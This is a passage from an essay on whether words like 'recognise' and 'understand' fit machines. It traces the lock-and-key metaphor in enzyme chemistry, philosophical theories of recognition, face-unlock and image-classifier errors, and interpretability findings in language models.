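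Comparing "understand" with "blueprint" and "roadblock" calls for caution for another reason. Hardly anyone handles real blueprints any more, so people are seldom reminded of that word's old meaning, but they say many times a day that someone understands or doesn't. Bowdle and Gentner assume that listeners call up both meanings of a conventional metaphor at once, and that context helps decide between them. Queloz cites the linguist Cornelia Müller's related idea that such metaphors are asleep and can wake up. For an engineer adjusting the weights in a network, everything in the context favours the technical sense of "attention", and the psychological sense probably won't come to mind. Someone who has just told a chatbot about a death in the family reads the reply "I understand" in the kind of setting where she learned the word's original meaning, so she is more likely to think of that meaning.

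## What did the lock-and-key comparison do in chemistry?

Chemists have used both a mechanical comparison and a mental word for the same thing. They say that an *enzyme*, a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction, fits the substance it acts on as a lock fits its key, and that molecules "recognise" each other. Both expressions are now very familiar, and later chemists could check them against the molecules.

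### Fischer's sugars

The German chemist Emil Fischer introduced the lock-and-key comparison in 1894. The publisher's description of Rebecca Mertens's *The Construction of Analogy-Based Research Programs* (2019) gives the date as 1899, but Frieder Lichtenthaler's *100 Years "Schlüssel-Schloss-Prinzip"* (1994) traces the phrase to a paper in the 1894 volume of the German Chemical Society's journal and reproduces the paper's first page.

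Fischer had spent years working out how the atoms in sugars are arranged in space, which left him with an unrivalled stock of rare sugars. Glucose, mannose, galactose and talose contain the same atoms joined in the same order and differ only in which side of the molecule certain groups point to. Fischer and his colleague Hans Thierfelder put small samples, some only 70 milligrams, into tiny flasks with pure strains of yeast. If the yeast fermented the sugar, it gave off carbon dioxide, which clouded a solution of barium hydroxide.

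The yeasts generally fermented glucose and mannose well and galactose less readily, but they did not ferment talose. Talose differs from galactose by the same small change that separates mannose from glucose. The yeasts tolerated that change in glucose but not in galactose, which already differed from glucose in another place. Fischer concluded that a sugar had to be close enough in shape to glucose for the yeasts to ferment it.

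He then tested extracts, instead of whole yeast, on glucosides, compounds in which glucose is joined to another group by a link that can point in either of two directions. Yeast extract split the compounds with one kind of link, and bitter almond extract split those with the other. To explain this, Fischer wrote that "enzyme and glucoside have to fit together like lock and key" for one to act chemically on the other.

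The comparison explained how a substance with no power of choice could act so differently on two nearly identical molecules. Louis Pasteur had held that only living things could produce certain substances in one of their two mirror-image forms without the other. Fischer argued that the shape of the molecules already present in a plant could account for this, and that there was no difference in kind between the chemistry of a cell and that of a flask. He used the lock, as Searle used the automatic door, to argue against a claim that there was something special inside, but Fischer had measurements showing that shape made the difference.

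Fischer added only one thing to the comparison. Some yeasts ferment more sugars than others, so he distinguished a main key from special keys, much as a caretaker's key differs from a tenant's. This seems to make the enzyme the key and the sugar the lock, whereas textbooks now reverse the roles. He evidently did not care much about the details. In 1898 he wrote that he was far from ranking the idea with the established theories of chemistry, and that nobody could test it thoroughly until chemists had isolated pure enzymes. According to Lichtenthaler, he published over 400 more papers after 1894 and mentioned the lock and key in only three of them.

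### How the comparison guided research

Other scientists used the comparison more boldly. From 1897 the German physician Paul Ehrlich used it to explain immunity. He supposed that cells carry side chains and that a poison binds to the side chain it fits. The cell, he thought, then makes too many of these chains and sheds some into the blood, where they act as antibodies. In 1914 the American biologist Frank Lillie drew a diagram of fertilisation in which the egg, the sperm and several substances had matching parts. Lichtenthaler calls Lillie's scheme dangerously elaborate given how few secure data there were at the time. He thinks that both theories survived only in very general terms, and that Fischer's comparison may have lasted because it left the details open.

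Mertens explains more fully why the comparison lasted. She argues that it held research programmes together across generations, because scientists kept building new models from it and so preserved a core of shared ideas. Her history runs from Fischer's sugars through the study of antibodies to the chemist Linus Pauling and his group at the California Institute of Technology between 1930 and 1960, whom she covers in the chapter *Lock-and-key foundations for molecular biology*.

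Continuity of this kind does not guarantee that the models are right. The body makes antibodies of many shapes before a foreign molecule arrives. Ehrlich's earlier account was closer to this than Pauling's 1940 proposal that an antibody gets its shape by folding against the foreign molecule, as if against a mould. Both men used the idea of matching shapes, which suggested what to look for but didn't explain how the match arose.

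### What a rigid lock could not explain

The American biochemist Daniel Koshland began to doubt the comparison when he thought about water, as he describes in *The Key-Lock Theory and the Induced Fit Theory* (1994). The enzyme hexokinase moves a phosphate group from ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy, to glucose. Glucose accepts the phosphate at a group of one oxygen and one hydrogen atom, and water has a group that would do just as well. At 5 millimoles of glucose per litre, about the level in human blood, there are also some 11,000 water molecules for every molecule of glucose. If the enzyme had a rigid site that was always in its working shape, water would fill it whenever glucose was absent, and the cell would waste its ATP.

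Weak binding could explain why small molecules fail to react even if the lock is rigid, but Koshland also knew of molecules that bound tightly and still did not react. One ring-shaped sugar stuck firmly to an enzyme that cuts long chains of sugar but was not cut itself. Some inhibitors also stopped an enzyme from working without stopping its substrate from binding. Neither observation made sense if fitting the site was all that mattered.

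In *Application of a Theory of Enzyme Specificity to Protein Synthesis* (1958), Koshland proposed what became known as *induced fit*. According to this theory, an enzyme works only if its reactive groups are in exactly the right position. The substrate changes the enzyme's shape as it binds, which brings these groups into position. A molecule that is not a substrate may bind, but it doesn't produce the right change. Koshland compared induced fit to a hand entering a glove.

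The theory made predictions that the rigid-lock model did not. Xylose is a sugar much like glucose, but it lacks the part that takes the phosphate from ATP. If xylose could push hexokinase into its working shape, water might take the phosphate instead. Alberto Sols and his colleagues found that hexokinase did break down more ATP when xylose was present. Koshland and John Yankeelov tried a more direct test on another enzyme, phosphoglucomutase. They reasoned that a molecule binding to a rigid surface can cover chemical groups but can't uncover any. They found that a buried sulphur-containing group became exposed when the substrate bound.

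Even so, many biologists were slow to accept the idea. Koshland recalls that Fischer's theory was "deep in the hearts of scientists and journal editors", and that he had great difficulty publishing his own. The first detailed enzyme structures, from X-ray studies in the 1960s, showed small changes of shape on binding, which most people dismissed as unimportant. Larger changes in other enzymes finally convinced them, above all in hexokinase, which closes around glucose. Koshland (1998) later argued that the small changes had mattered too, since a shift of one ångström, less than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms, can switch a protein's function on or off. This account comes from the scientist whose theory prevailed, but the structures support his main point.

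Koshland denied that induced fit had refuted Fischer, although the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation says it "debunked" the lock and key. He kept the idea that enzyme and substrate have complementary shapes and dropped only the rigidity, which Fischer's sentence never mentioned. The rigid picture is nearly right for some enzymes. Those that use water to cut other molecules change shape least, as Koshland's reasoning would suggest, because they do not need to keep water out.

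In *What's in a name?*, Orosz and Vértessy (2021) trace the history of an alternative to induced fit, which two Hungarian biochemists developed in the 1960s and others later revived as "conformational selection". On this account, the protein is always shifting between shapes, and the other molecule binds to one that already fits. In some cases, the protein (the lock) may take on its open shape before the other molecule (the key) arrives.

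The lock-and-key comparison misled chemists mainly because they used only one feature of the lock, the match between its outline and the key's, which Koshland rightly likened to a jigsaw puzzle. Comparing enzymes with a real lock, which has moving pins, would have misled them less. A lock with no key in it is like hexokinase without glucose, and a wrong key that goes in but won't turn is like a molecule that binds without reacting. The right key lines up the pins, much as the right molecule aligns the reactive groups in Koshland's account.

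Other parts of the comparison fail even for people who know locks well. A key comes out of a lock unchanged, but an enzyme changes its substrate. The retired anaesthetist Neville Goodman points out in *Neville Goodman's metaphor watch* that the substrate splits or joins with something else, and that binding doesn't open the enzyme. He still thinks the metaphor is good for explaining the basic idea, and cancer doctors use it with their patients.

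### Whether molecules recognise each other

"Molecular recognition" is now the usual name for a field of research. In his encyclopedia article *Molecular recognition*, the chemist Julius Rebek defines the term as the ability of chemical and biological systems to distinguish between molecules and regulate behaviour accordingly. The definition doesn't require awareness, and a chemist can check whether a system meets it by measuring which molecules bind to each other and what happens next.

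Chemistry World's *The chemical absurdity of molecular recognition* objects that many biological models depend on an agency that molecules lack. It criticises a popular account of cells in which molecules pick out their proper partners from a crowd, and these "choosy handshakes" form neat pathways that carry information reliably.

The word "choosy" is misleading because it suggests a preference that doesn't depend on numbers, while a protein's binding depends on how common each molecule is as well as how well it fits. Molecules in a cell collide at random, and the better-fitting ones stay together longer. Suppose that molecules A and B compete for the same site on a protein. At equilibrium, the ratio of sites holding A to sites holding B is ([A]/K_A)/([B]/K_B), where [A] is the concentration of free A and K_A is the concentration at which A alone would fill half the sites, so a small K means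 tight binding. If A binds a hundred times more tightly than B and the two are equally common, A holds a hundred times as many sites. If B is a hundred times more common, they hold equal numbers.

Some signals in the body have no single correct partner. Quanta Magazine's *Biologists Rethink the Logic Behind Cells' Molecular Signals* describes BMPs, a family of proteins that carry signals between cells. Each pair of BMP molecules can bind to several different pairs of receptors, more tightly to some than to others, so the magazine compares them to Lego bricks rather than to locks and keys. This supports the complaint in Chemistry World about describing molecules as choosy, but it counts equally against the lock-and-key comparison, because "recognition" and "lock and key" both suggest one right partner and a definite yes or no.

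Walker Trimble, in *Scientific Representation* (2025), argues that "recognition" describes how plants and fungi form partnerships better than the lock-and-key comparison does. Many plants live with fungi that grow into their roots. The plant supplies sugars, and the fungus supplies nutrients from the soil. Other fungi cause disease, so both partners have elaborate surface structures that help the right root and the right fungus to join. Biologists call these structures "decoration" and the process "recognition".

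Trimble argues that recognition differs from an ordinary reaction because both partners remain intact and something further follows. Nobody would say that silver and sulphuric acid recognise each other when they react. In recognition, each partner uses energy to be ready for the other, which Trimble calls "anxiety". Each also displays its own surface and examines the other's, which he calls "preening" and "perusing". Finally, they either engage or don't, and only this step resembles a key in a lock.

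Trimble is right that the lock comparison is too one-sided, since the key does not test the lock and a door has no long partnership with whatever opens it. This supports describing the partners as testing each other over time, but it is less clear that the description has to be a mental one. "Anxiety" only adds a feeling to "spends energy on being ready", and Trimble himself calls the partners "purely insentient agents". He also offers no evidence that biologists who spoke of locks misunderstood the fungi, or that those who spoke of recognition understood them better.

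### Which wording misled chemists more?

On this evidence, the mechanical picture of a lock and key misled chemists. Belief in a rigid fit made a correct theory hard to publish and led people to dismiss shape changes visible in the first enzyme structures. There is no comparable record of chemists going wrong because they thought molecules notice or know things. The clearest fault critics can find with the word "recognition" is that it makes binding sound more exact than it is, but the lock-and-key comparison does the same.

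The lock-and-key comparison misled chemists partly because it was specific about the parts of an enzyme, but this also allowed Koshland to show where it was wrong. The word "recognition" was so vague about how molecules bind that it fitted the rigid and flexible theories equally well, which made it less likely to mislead chemists but also less useful to them.

The case shows that specialists can use a mental word like "recognise" in a technical sense for decades without coming to believe that the things it describes have minds. It gives less reason to expect the same of words about chatbots. Chemists agreed from the start that enzymes have no minds, whereas people disagree about whether chatbots understand anything, so the word "understand" can prejudge an open question. The chemical term was also used mostly by specialists who could measure binding for themselves. Most people who hear that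 a chatbot understands them can't inspect how it works, and they may have just had a conversation in which it told them that it understood.

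## What must a machine do to recognise something?

Julius Rebek's definition of molecular recognition requires only that a system distinguish between molecules and regulate its behaviour accordingly. A lock does much the same with keys. Anyone who thinks recognising a face takes more has to say what else is needed. Philosophers have proposed several conditions since the 1960s, when engineers were trying to build machines that could read handwriting.

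### Classifying and recognising

One of the first was Kenneth Sayre, an American philosopher at the University of Notre Dame. According to a short review of his book *Recognition* (1965), he thought engineers were having trouble getting machines to recognise handwriting partly because they confused classification with recognition.

Ordinary English distinguishes classifying from recognising. Someone who sorts photographs into piles has classified them all, including any she put in the wrong pile. But if she picks out a man as her brother and he turns out to be a stranger, she only thought she recognised her brother. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle called verbs like "win" and "find" achievement words because they apply only when an attempt succeeds, and the same is true of "recognise".

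Handwriting shows that a machine may also have to separate out the things it classifies. In joined-up writing, "clear" can look just like "dear". A program has to divide the word into letters before it can classify them, but it can't tell where to divide it until it knows which letters they are. Engineers call this Sayre's paradox. A lock doesn't have this problem, because the keyway holds the key in place and lines up each cut with its own pin.

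Some people concluded that machines would never read as we do. *Some Doubts About "Turing Machine Arguments"* (Heffernan, 1978) quotes their argument that people rely on context, grasp wholes even when the parts vary, and fill in what is missing, so no computer could learn to recognise every pattern. The philosopher R. J. Nelson attacked this argument in *On Mechanical Recognition* (1976), arguing that a machine can find different patterns in the same set of examples and the same pattern in entirely different sets. He argued that it can also recognise incomplete patterns and family resemblances, where the members of a group share no single feature.

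His tools came from automata theory, the mathematics of abstract machines that have a set of internal states and a rule giving the next state for each state and input. Such a rule can make a machine's output depend on context. In an invented example, a machine is given a badly written mark that could be either a "B" or a "13". If it has just read "A", it is in state L, and the mark leads to the output "B". If it has just read "12", it is in state N, and the same mark leads to the output "13".

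In *Turing Machine Arguments*, Nelson (1980) says his result shows that computers can in principle recognise the patterns that people can. He adds that Heffernan questions his background assumptions, not his proofs. But a proof that suitable rules exist doesn't help anyone find the rules for faces, or show whether following them amounts to recognising. A push-button lock with the code 2-5-2 is still just a lock, even though it is sensitive to context in a small way, treating the first 2 differently from the second.

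In his review of Nelson's *The Logic of Mind* (1982), David Israel explains that the theory covers what Nelson called perceptual takings, such as seeing a hat to be red. Nelson excluded "raw feels", such as pain. On his view, a machine could recognise a hat without having any conscious experience of seeing it.

### Information and learning

The American philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain recognition in terms of information. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives an exact definition. A signal r carries the information that a thing s has the property F if

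P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows. In words, the signal makes certain something that was not certain before. When the plug of a lock turns, this carries the information that every gap between the pins is at the shear line. It does not carry the information that the tenant's key is in the lock, since the master key or a pick would have turned the plug too.

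Dretske required certainty, a strict standard, because a lower one can fail when information passes through several steps. Suppose that C makes B 91 per cent likely and B makes A 91 per cent likely. C may then make A only about 83 per cent likely. If 90 per cent were enough, C would carry information about B, and B about A, but C would carry none about A. Dretske answered the objection that nothing is ever certain by saying that we always treat some conditions as fixed, for instance that the spring in a meter hasn't broken. He admitted that our choice of these conditions is somewhat arbitrary.

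His own example of a missing certainty also applies to phones. A woman sees Jimmy walk in and correctly believes that he is home. But if his twin Johnny might have walked in instead, she doesn't know that it is Jimmy, even if Johnny is rarely back so early.

Thermometers and radios carry information without recognising anything. Dretske's next condition is that the system must discard most of the information it receives. A picture of an apple carries the information that the object is an apple, along with its colour, size and surroundings. A system that recognises apples must enter the same kind of state for every apple. A program that reads the letter A must ignore its size, slant and colour. If it merely passed everything along, Dretske wrote, "it could not be credited with recognizing anything at all".

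A lock passes even this test, because it ignores the key's colour, its metal and the shape of its handle. But everything that opens the lock shares a simple physical property, which is lifting the pins to the right heights. Dretske thought that we have to talk about information when the inputs share no such property. For example, pictures of one face in sunlight, in lamplight and from the side have no arrangement of light and dark in common.

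A further condition is needed because, on Dretske's definition, information is always true. Nothing can carry the information that a bird is present when there is no bird, but people sometimes mistake other things for birds. To account for such errors, Dretske compared the mind with a map. Blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers use it for that purpose, and it still means water if someone prints it over dry land. Brain states have no mapmaker, so he proposed that they get their purpose from learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals and corrects her until some state of her brain responds to birds. If that state later occurs when she sees an aeroplane, and she says "bird", the thing it was trained to indicate is absent. The capacity of an inner state to stand for something that is not so is called *misrepresentation*.

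Dretske's rule is that the child has learned to recognise whatever property causes her response. Every sample of water that a teacher shows her contains oxygen atoms, so we can't tell from those samples alone whether she has learned to recognise water or oxygen. To find out, we can try her with rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water, and we can test a machine in the same way.

### Checking a face

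A phone's face check meets several of these conditions. Real systems describe a face with a long list of numbers. FaceNet, which Google researchers published in 2015, uses 128. Its training program took three pictures at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else. It adjusted the network until the lists for the same person were closer to each other, by a set margin, than either was to the third picture's list. The example below uses an invented phone that describes a face with only two numbers.

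Its stored list for the owner is (0.6, 0.8). It compares lists by *cosine similarity*, which measures how nearly they point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| |b|),

where |a| is the length of a, or √(a₁² + a₂²). Two lists that point the same way score 1. The phone unlocks at 0.90 or more.

Today the light is different, and the owner's face gives (0.8, 0.6). Both lists have length 1, so the score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the phone unlocks. A stranger's face gives (1, 0), which scores 0.60, and the phone stays locked. The owner's twin's face gives (0.5, 0.87), which scores about 0.99, and the phone unlocks for her too.

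The twin scores higher than the owner, so no limit can admit the owner and refuse her twin. If the maker raises the limit to 0.97, the phone will refuse the owner and still admit the twin. The problem is in the lists, so only more pictures of the owner, or a network that gives the twins less similar lists, would help.

The last step, comparing the new list with the stored one, is the part that works like a lock, and it is not unusually selective. Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone with Face ID at less than one in a million, and warns that the risk is greater with twins and similar-looking siblings. A lock with eight pins and six possible depths for each has 6⁸ = 1,679,616 patterns, so a random key also has less than a one in a million chance of opening it.

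Unlike the lock, the phone has a step before that one, in which a trained network turns pictures that share no simple physical property into similar lists. The phone's stored pattern also comes from an earlier scan of the owner's face, whereas a locksmith can set the pins before anyone has cut the key. "Recognise" originally meant to know again, and in this limited respect the phone is closer to the porter than to the lock.

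The twin would probably fool the porter as well, so the comparison between him and the phone still holds. By Dretske's standard, neither can know that the person is the owner as long as it might be her twin, even when they are right.

### Horses, and cows on dark nights

The phone made a mistake about the twin only if its inner state means "the owner". If the state means "a face that scores at least 0.90", it was correct, because the twin's face does score that high.

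Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, a disjunction being a statement of the form "this or that". The American philosopher Jerry Fodor gave it its best-known form in 1984, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. The problem arises from a simple theory, which Cummins sets out in *Covariance II*, that a symbol stands for whatever reliably causes it.

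Suppose that horses reliably cause a certain state in someone's head, and so do cows on dark nights. We want to say that the state means "horse" and that she is wrong about the cows. But if a state means whatever reliably causes it, this one means "horse or cow on a dark night", and she is right about the cows. The same reasoning applies to any other mistake, such as taking a large dog in fog for a horse, so on this view a state can never misrepresent anything.

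Dretske answered that the lessons alone fix what the state means. The child learned from horses, so the state means "horse", and she makes an error if a cow triggers it afterwards. Fodor objected that a cow on a dark night would also have triggered the state during the lessons if the teacher had happened to show her one, so the lessons never ruled cows out. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, also argues that learning fails to make error possible in the way Dretske needed. The objection matters in practice to anyone who trains a network, because training pictures that include no cows at night do not determine what the network will do with one.

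In 1987 Fodor offered his own solution, asymmetric dependence. Cows trigger the state only because horses do and cows can look like horses. If horses stopped triggering it, cows would stop too, but if cows stopped, perhaps because of better lighting, horses would still trigger it. The state means whatever the other triggers depend on, which is horses.

On this test, the phone's state seems to mean "the owner". The twin can unlock the phone only because the owner registered her own face, and a better network would reject the twin and still accept the owner. But the same seems true of a lock. Lifting the pins to certain heights with a pick opens the lock only because the locksmith set it for a key that lifts them to those heights, and a lock that resisted picks would still open with its key. If a lock's state can mean "the lock's key" on this test, the test can't distinguish recognition from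 selective response.

A third group of answers appeals to function. Feser (2010) explains Dretske's version with a doorbell. When a faulty doorbell rings by itself, the ring still means that someone is at the door, because the doorbell's function is to signal that. But it has that function only because we gave it one. Dretske looked for functions that nobody had given, and found a candidate in certain marine bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that turn them towards magnetic north. In the northern hemisphere, this leads them downwards, away from the oxygen near the surface, which can kill them. A bar magnet held over the water can lead them up into the oxygen. This looks like an error by a standard that comes from the bacteria's own needs, not from a designer.

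Even here, it is hard to say what the state means. The magnet shows the direction of the local magnetic field quite accurately, so there is an error only if the state is about oxygen. Frogs raise the same difficulty, because a frog snaps at any small black dot as well as at flies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the frog's eye may have evolved to find dots, which were flies often enough to feed it. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* describes an answer based on how an animal uses the signal. Some monkeys climb trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. The first call means "leopard" because climbing a tree is the right response to a leopard. By the same reasoning, the frog's signal means food, since the frog swallows what it catches.

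These theories make room for error, but philosophers still disagree about whether they give mental states exact meanings. In an online discussion titled *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, one participant argues that the relations these theories rely on connect a mental state to parts of cows just as well as to whole cows. If that is right, it is a problem for human thoughts as much as for machines. Nobody can fully explain what makes the porter's inner state mean "owner", so it would be unfair to deny that a phone recognises its owner on the grounds that nobody can explain this for the phone.

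### Whose mistake is it?

The table below applies the conditions to five devices. All five respond selectively, so the differences lie in the other columns.

| Device | What its response depends on | Copes with varied examples? | Learned its role? | A typical error | Whose standard makes it an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | The heights of its pins | No | No, a locksmith set it | Opens to a pick | The owner's and locksmith's |
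| Thermostat | The temperature at its sensor | No | No, the maker built it in | Leaves a cold room unheated because a lamp warms the sensor | The maker's and householder's |
| Coin-operated machine | The size, weight and metal of a disc | Slightly, as with worn coins | No, the maker set its limits | Accepts a blank disc | The maker's and operator's |
| Phone that checks a face | The similarity between two lists of numbers | Yes | Yes, from many faces and then the owner's | Unlocks for a twin | The maker's and owner's |
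| Image classifier | Whatever features of the training pictures went with the labels | Yes | Yes, from labelled pictures | Labels an aeroplane "bird" | That of the people who chose the labels |

The thermostat by the lamp measures the air around it correctly. Although McCarthy's account allows it to have a false belief, it is wrong only because somebody wants it to heat the room. An example from Daniel Dennett makes this dependence even clearer. He imagined moving a drinks machine that accepts American quarters to Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight. Accepting the Panamanian coin was an error in the United States but is what the operator wants in Panama, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

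The phone and the classifier came to respond as they do in a different way from the other three devices, but people set the standard for what counts as an error in all five. Unlocking for the twin does not harm the phone, and if the twins agreed to share it, unlocking for either one would no longer be an error. This suggests that misrepresentation, the condition many philosophers have cared about most, separates all five devices from the bacteria, which die when they go the wrong way.

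A standard may still belong to a system even if someone else supplied it. The child who calls an aeroplane a bird got her standard from a teacher, but she can come to use it without the teacher. She may notice that the aeroplane never flaps its wings and take back what she said. A classifier that only outputs a label can't do this. Some phones come a little closer. Apple says that when a face narrowly fails to match and the user then enters the passcode, Face ID may add the new picture to its stored data. The phone corrects itself, but its maker chose the passcode as the test and its owner set it. Whether a machine could have a standard more fully its own depends on what it can check and how its errors affect it, and neither follows from its being good at matching faces.

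### A robot that picks apples

Even if the maker sets the standard, the people who use a machine still need to know what it responds to. In Brookings' *The danger of anthropomorphic language in robotic AI systems*, the engineer Cindy Grimm imagines a manager who orders a robot that can see an apple and pick it up. Its camera detects red pixels forming a rough circle. The robot estimates the circle's position from two pictures, moves its gripper there, closes it and lifts. When someone walks past in a T-shirt with a hot-air balloon on it, the robot tries to drive its gripper through him.

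Grimm argues that nobody who knew about the red circles would be surprised, but a manager who had heard only that the robot "sees apples" would be shocked. A person who sees an apple takes it to be something that fits in the hand, smells, crunches and grows on trees. She prefers to say that the robot "detects an object that has the appearance of an apple", because "detect" makes people ask which sensor it uses and when it fails.

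The Canadian educational technologist Stephen Downes accepts Grimm's warning that human words can lead people to credit machines with abilities they lack, but he calls her description of the robot irresponsible. He says that in modern AI a machine may recognise an apple in a way "very similar" to the way a human does, and that using the same words for both makes it easier for us to learn about people from machines. He gives no evidence for the similarity in his short reply. He also overlooks a later passage in which Grimm describes a system that compares pixels with patterns learned from millions of labelled images. Even that description, though, sounds more like matching whole pictures than what a trained network does.

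Their disagreement depends on what classifiers respond to, and researchers have investigated this much as Dretske tested the child with rust and air, by separating properties that usually go together and seeing which one the response follows. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the surface, about 96 per cent of people's matched the shape, compared with 22 per cent of a widely used network's. This result counts against Downes's view, but it doesn't fit Grimm's red circle either, because skin texture is neither a colour nor an outline.

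The gap depended on training. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same network on photographs repainted in the styles of various artists, which made texture an unreliable guide, it followed shape 81 per cent of the time. A very large network described by Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reached 87 per cent. Tom Burgert and colleagues argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that making a network choose between conflicting cues is a poor way to measure how much it needs each one. They removed shape, texture or colour in turn and found that the standard networks depended mostly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and those for satellite images more on texture.

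So Downes is right that a modern classifier of everyday objects is not a detector of red circles. His claim that it works very much as people do is harder to defend. In its favour, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found in 2014 that networks trained to name objects also predicted the activity of nerve cells in the part of a monkey's brain that deals with objects, and that more accurate networks predicted it better. But Drew Linsley and colleagues reported in 2023 that as newer networks became more accurate at naming objects, they became worse models of that part of the brain.

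Some classifiers have also relied on cues that no person would use. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues, in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), examined an older kind of classifier that seemed good at finding horses. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its training set carried a photographer's tag in the corner. When the researchers removed the tag from such a picture, the classifier no longer found the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it labelled the car a horse. This is a real case of the disjunction problem, and it arose without poor viewing conditions such as a dark night. The categories "horse" and "horse or tag" gave the same answers on nearly every training picture, and nobody had specified which one the classifier should learn.

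In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures so slightly that people saw no difference, but an existing network now gave each one a wrong label, calling a dog a cat, for example. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures with the wrong labels. It still labelled ordinary photographs correctly more than half the time, where guessing would have been right one time in ten. The alterations must have contained faint patterns that people never notice but that do go with cats in ordinary photographs. A network that labels an altered dog "cat" is wrong by our standard, but it is responding to something that usually indicates a cat.

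In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI studied CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. One of its units responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man, which is far more abstract than responding to a pattern of pixels. CLIP also correctly identified a green apple as a Granny Smith. But when the researchers stuck a piece of paper with the handwritten word "iPod" on the apple, CLIP labelled it an iPod with more than 99 per cent confidence. Newer systems may well resist this trick. A buyer who had heard that CLIP "recognises apples" would not have expected the error. Grimm's preferred wording, that it "detects an object that has the appearance of an apple", would not have led her to expect it either, since the apple still looked like an apple.

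## What do language models have that a lock lacks?

A network that labels an apple "iPod" because of a piece of paper may have labelled thousands of apples correctly before. Its answers alone don't show what they depend on, so testing step 3 of the argument from the lock requires looking inside the network. For a chatbot, step 3 is the claim that the model produces likely words and nothing in it stands for what those words are about.

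The simplest sceptical claim, that a language model only counts which words follow which, doesn't explain how it can answer new messages. A program that worked this way could count how often "dog" and "cat" follow "the best pet is a" in its training text and pick the more frequent word. Engineers used such programs, called n-gram models, for decades. But nearly every long message to a chatbot is new, so such a program would have no counts for it. A sceptic can say instead that the model combines a great many shallow shortcuts, which is partly true and harder to refute.

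Matthieu Queloz's bow-tie account of "understanding" also depends on what is inside the machine, because something there has to support the inferences people draw from the word. He and Pierre Beckmann look for that support in *interpretability*, the research that examines trained networks to find out how they produce their outputs. Their paper *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the old philosophical idea that to understand something is to see connections. They distinguish three tiers. Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing, state-of-the-world understanding connects things with the facts about them, and principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. For each tier, they point to a mechanism that researchers have found in networks.

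### One inner state for many descriptions

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. A property of the text often corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, and researchers call such a direction a *feature*. They measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each number in the list by the matching number in the direction and adding the products. Suppose a model's lists had only two numbers, and a feature had the direction (0.6, 0.8). A text with the list (3, 4) would have the feature at strength 5, and a text with the list (4, −3) would have it at strength 0.

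Models seem to hold more features than there are numbers in their lists, so the features overlap. To separate them, researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rebuild each list by combining as few patterns as possible from a very large set.

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature became active in response to the bridge's name in several languages, descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", and photographs of the bridge. It reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the chatbot answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

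A lock also has an inner state that occurs with the right key, hardly ever occurs otherwise, and has an effect. But everything that produces this state lifts the pins to the same heights, whereas the model's bridge feature responds to both the bridge's name in Japanese and a photograph of it, which share no simple physical property. The lock's state only frees the plug, while the bridge feature can contribute to answers about which city the bridge is in, when it opened or who designed it.

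A further question is whether the feature is *about* the bridge or only correlates with it. Beckmann and Queloz cite the argument that training selects inner states for what they contribute, which gives those states a function and so makes it possible for them to be wrong. This is Fred Dretske's answer with training in place of the child's lessons, and Jerry Fodor's objection about cows on dark nights also applies to it.

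Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders yield plausible-looking features even from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. So how the model behaves when a feature is changed is better evidence than a list of texts in which the feature is active.

### Keeping track of a board

A model also has to connect the bridge with San Francisco. Beckmann and Queloz compare part of each layer to a switchboard, in which a large weight between two features makes activity in one raise activity in the other. These links stay fixed after training, but the world changes, and a model that follows a story or a game has to track the changes.

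Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. In Othello, a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own and flips them, so a disc may change colour many times during a game. The model still named legal moves almost every time, even in games that began with an opening move the researchers had excluded from its training data.

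To find out how, Li's team trained *probes*, small extra programs that read the state of each square from the model's inner numbers. The best had an error rate of only about 1.7 per cent. Neel Nanda and colleagues later showed that much simpler probes also work if the discs are classed as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". A working probe proves only that the inner numbers contain the information, as the height of a column of mercury contains the temperature. To test whether the model uses it, both teams altered the numbers as if a disc had changed colour or disappeared. The model then began to name moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

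A pin tumbler lock can't do anything like this, because its springs push the pins back and leave no trace of the last key. But Othello is a closed world of 64 squares. Nanda's team also found that the model seemed to rely less on the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler shortcuts were good enough by then.

### How a network learned to add on a clock

The best example of the third tier is a small network that adds numbers on a circle, as people do with the hours of the day. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2. In 2023 Nanda and another group of colleagues used a circle of 113 numbers, on which 55 + 71 makes 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. There are 113² = 12,769 such sums. The researchers trained the network on about 30 per cent of them and tested it on the rest.

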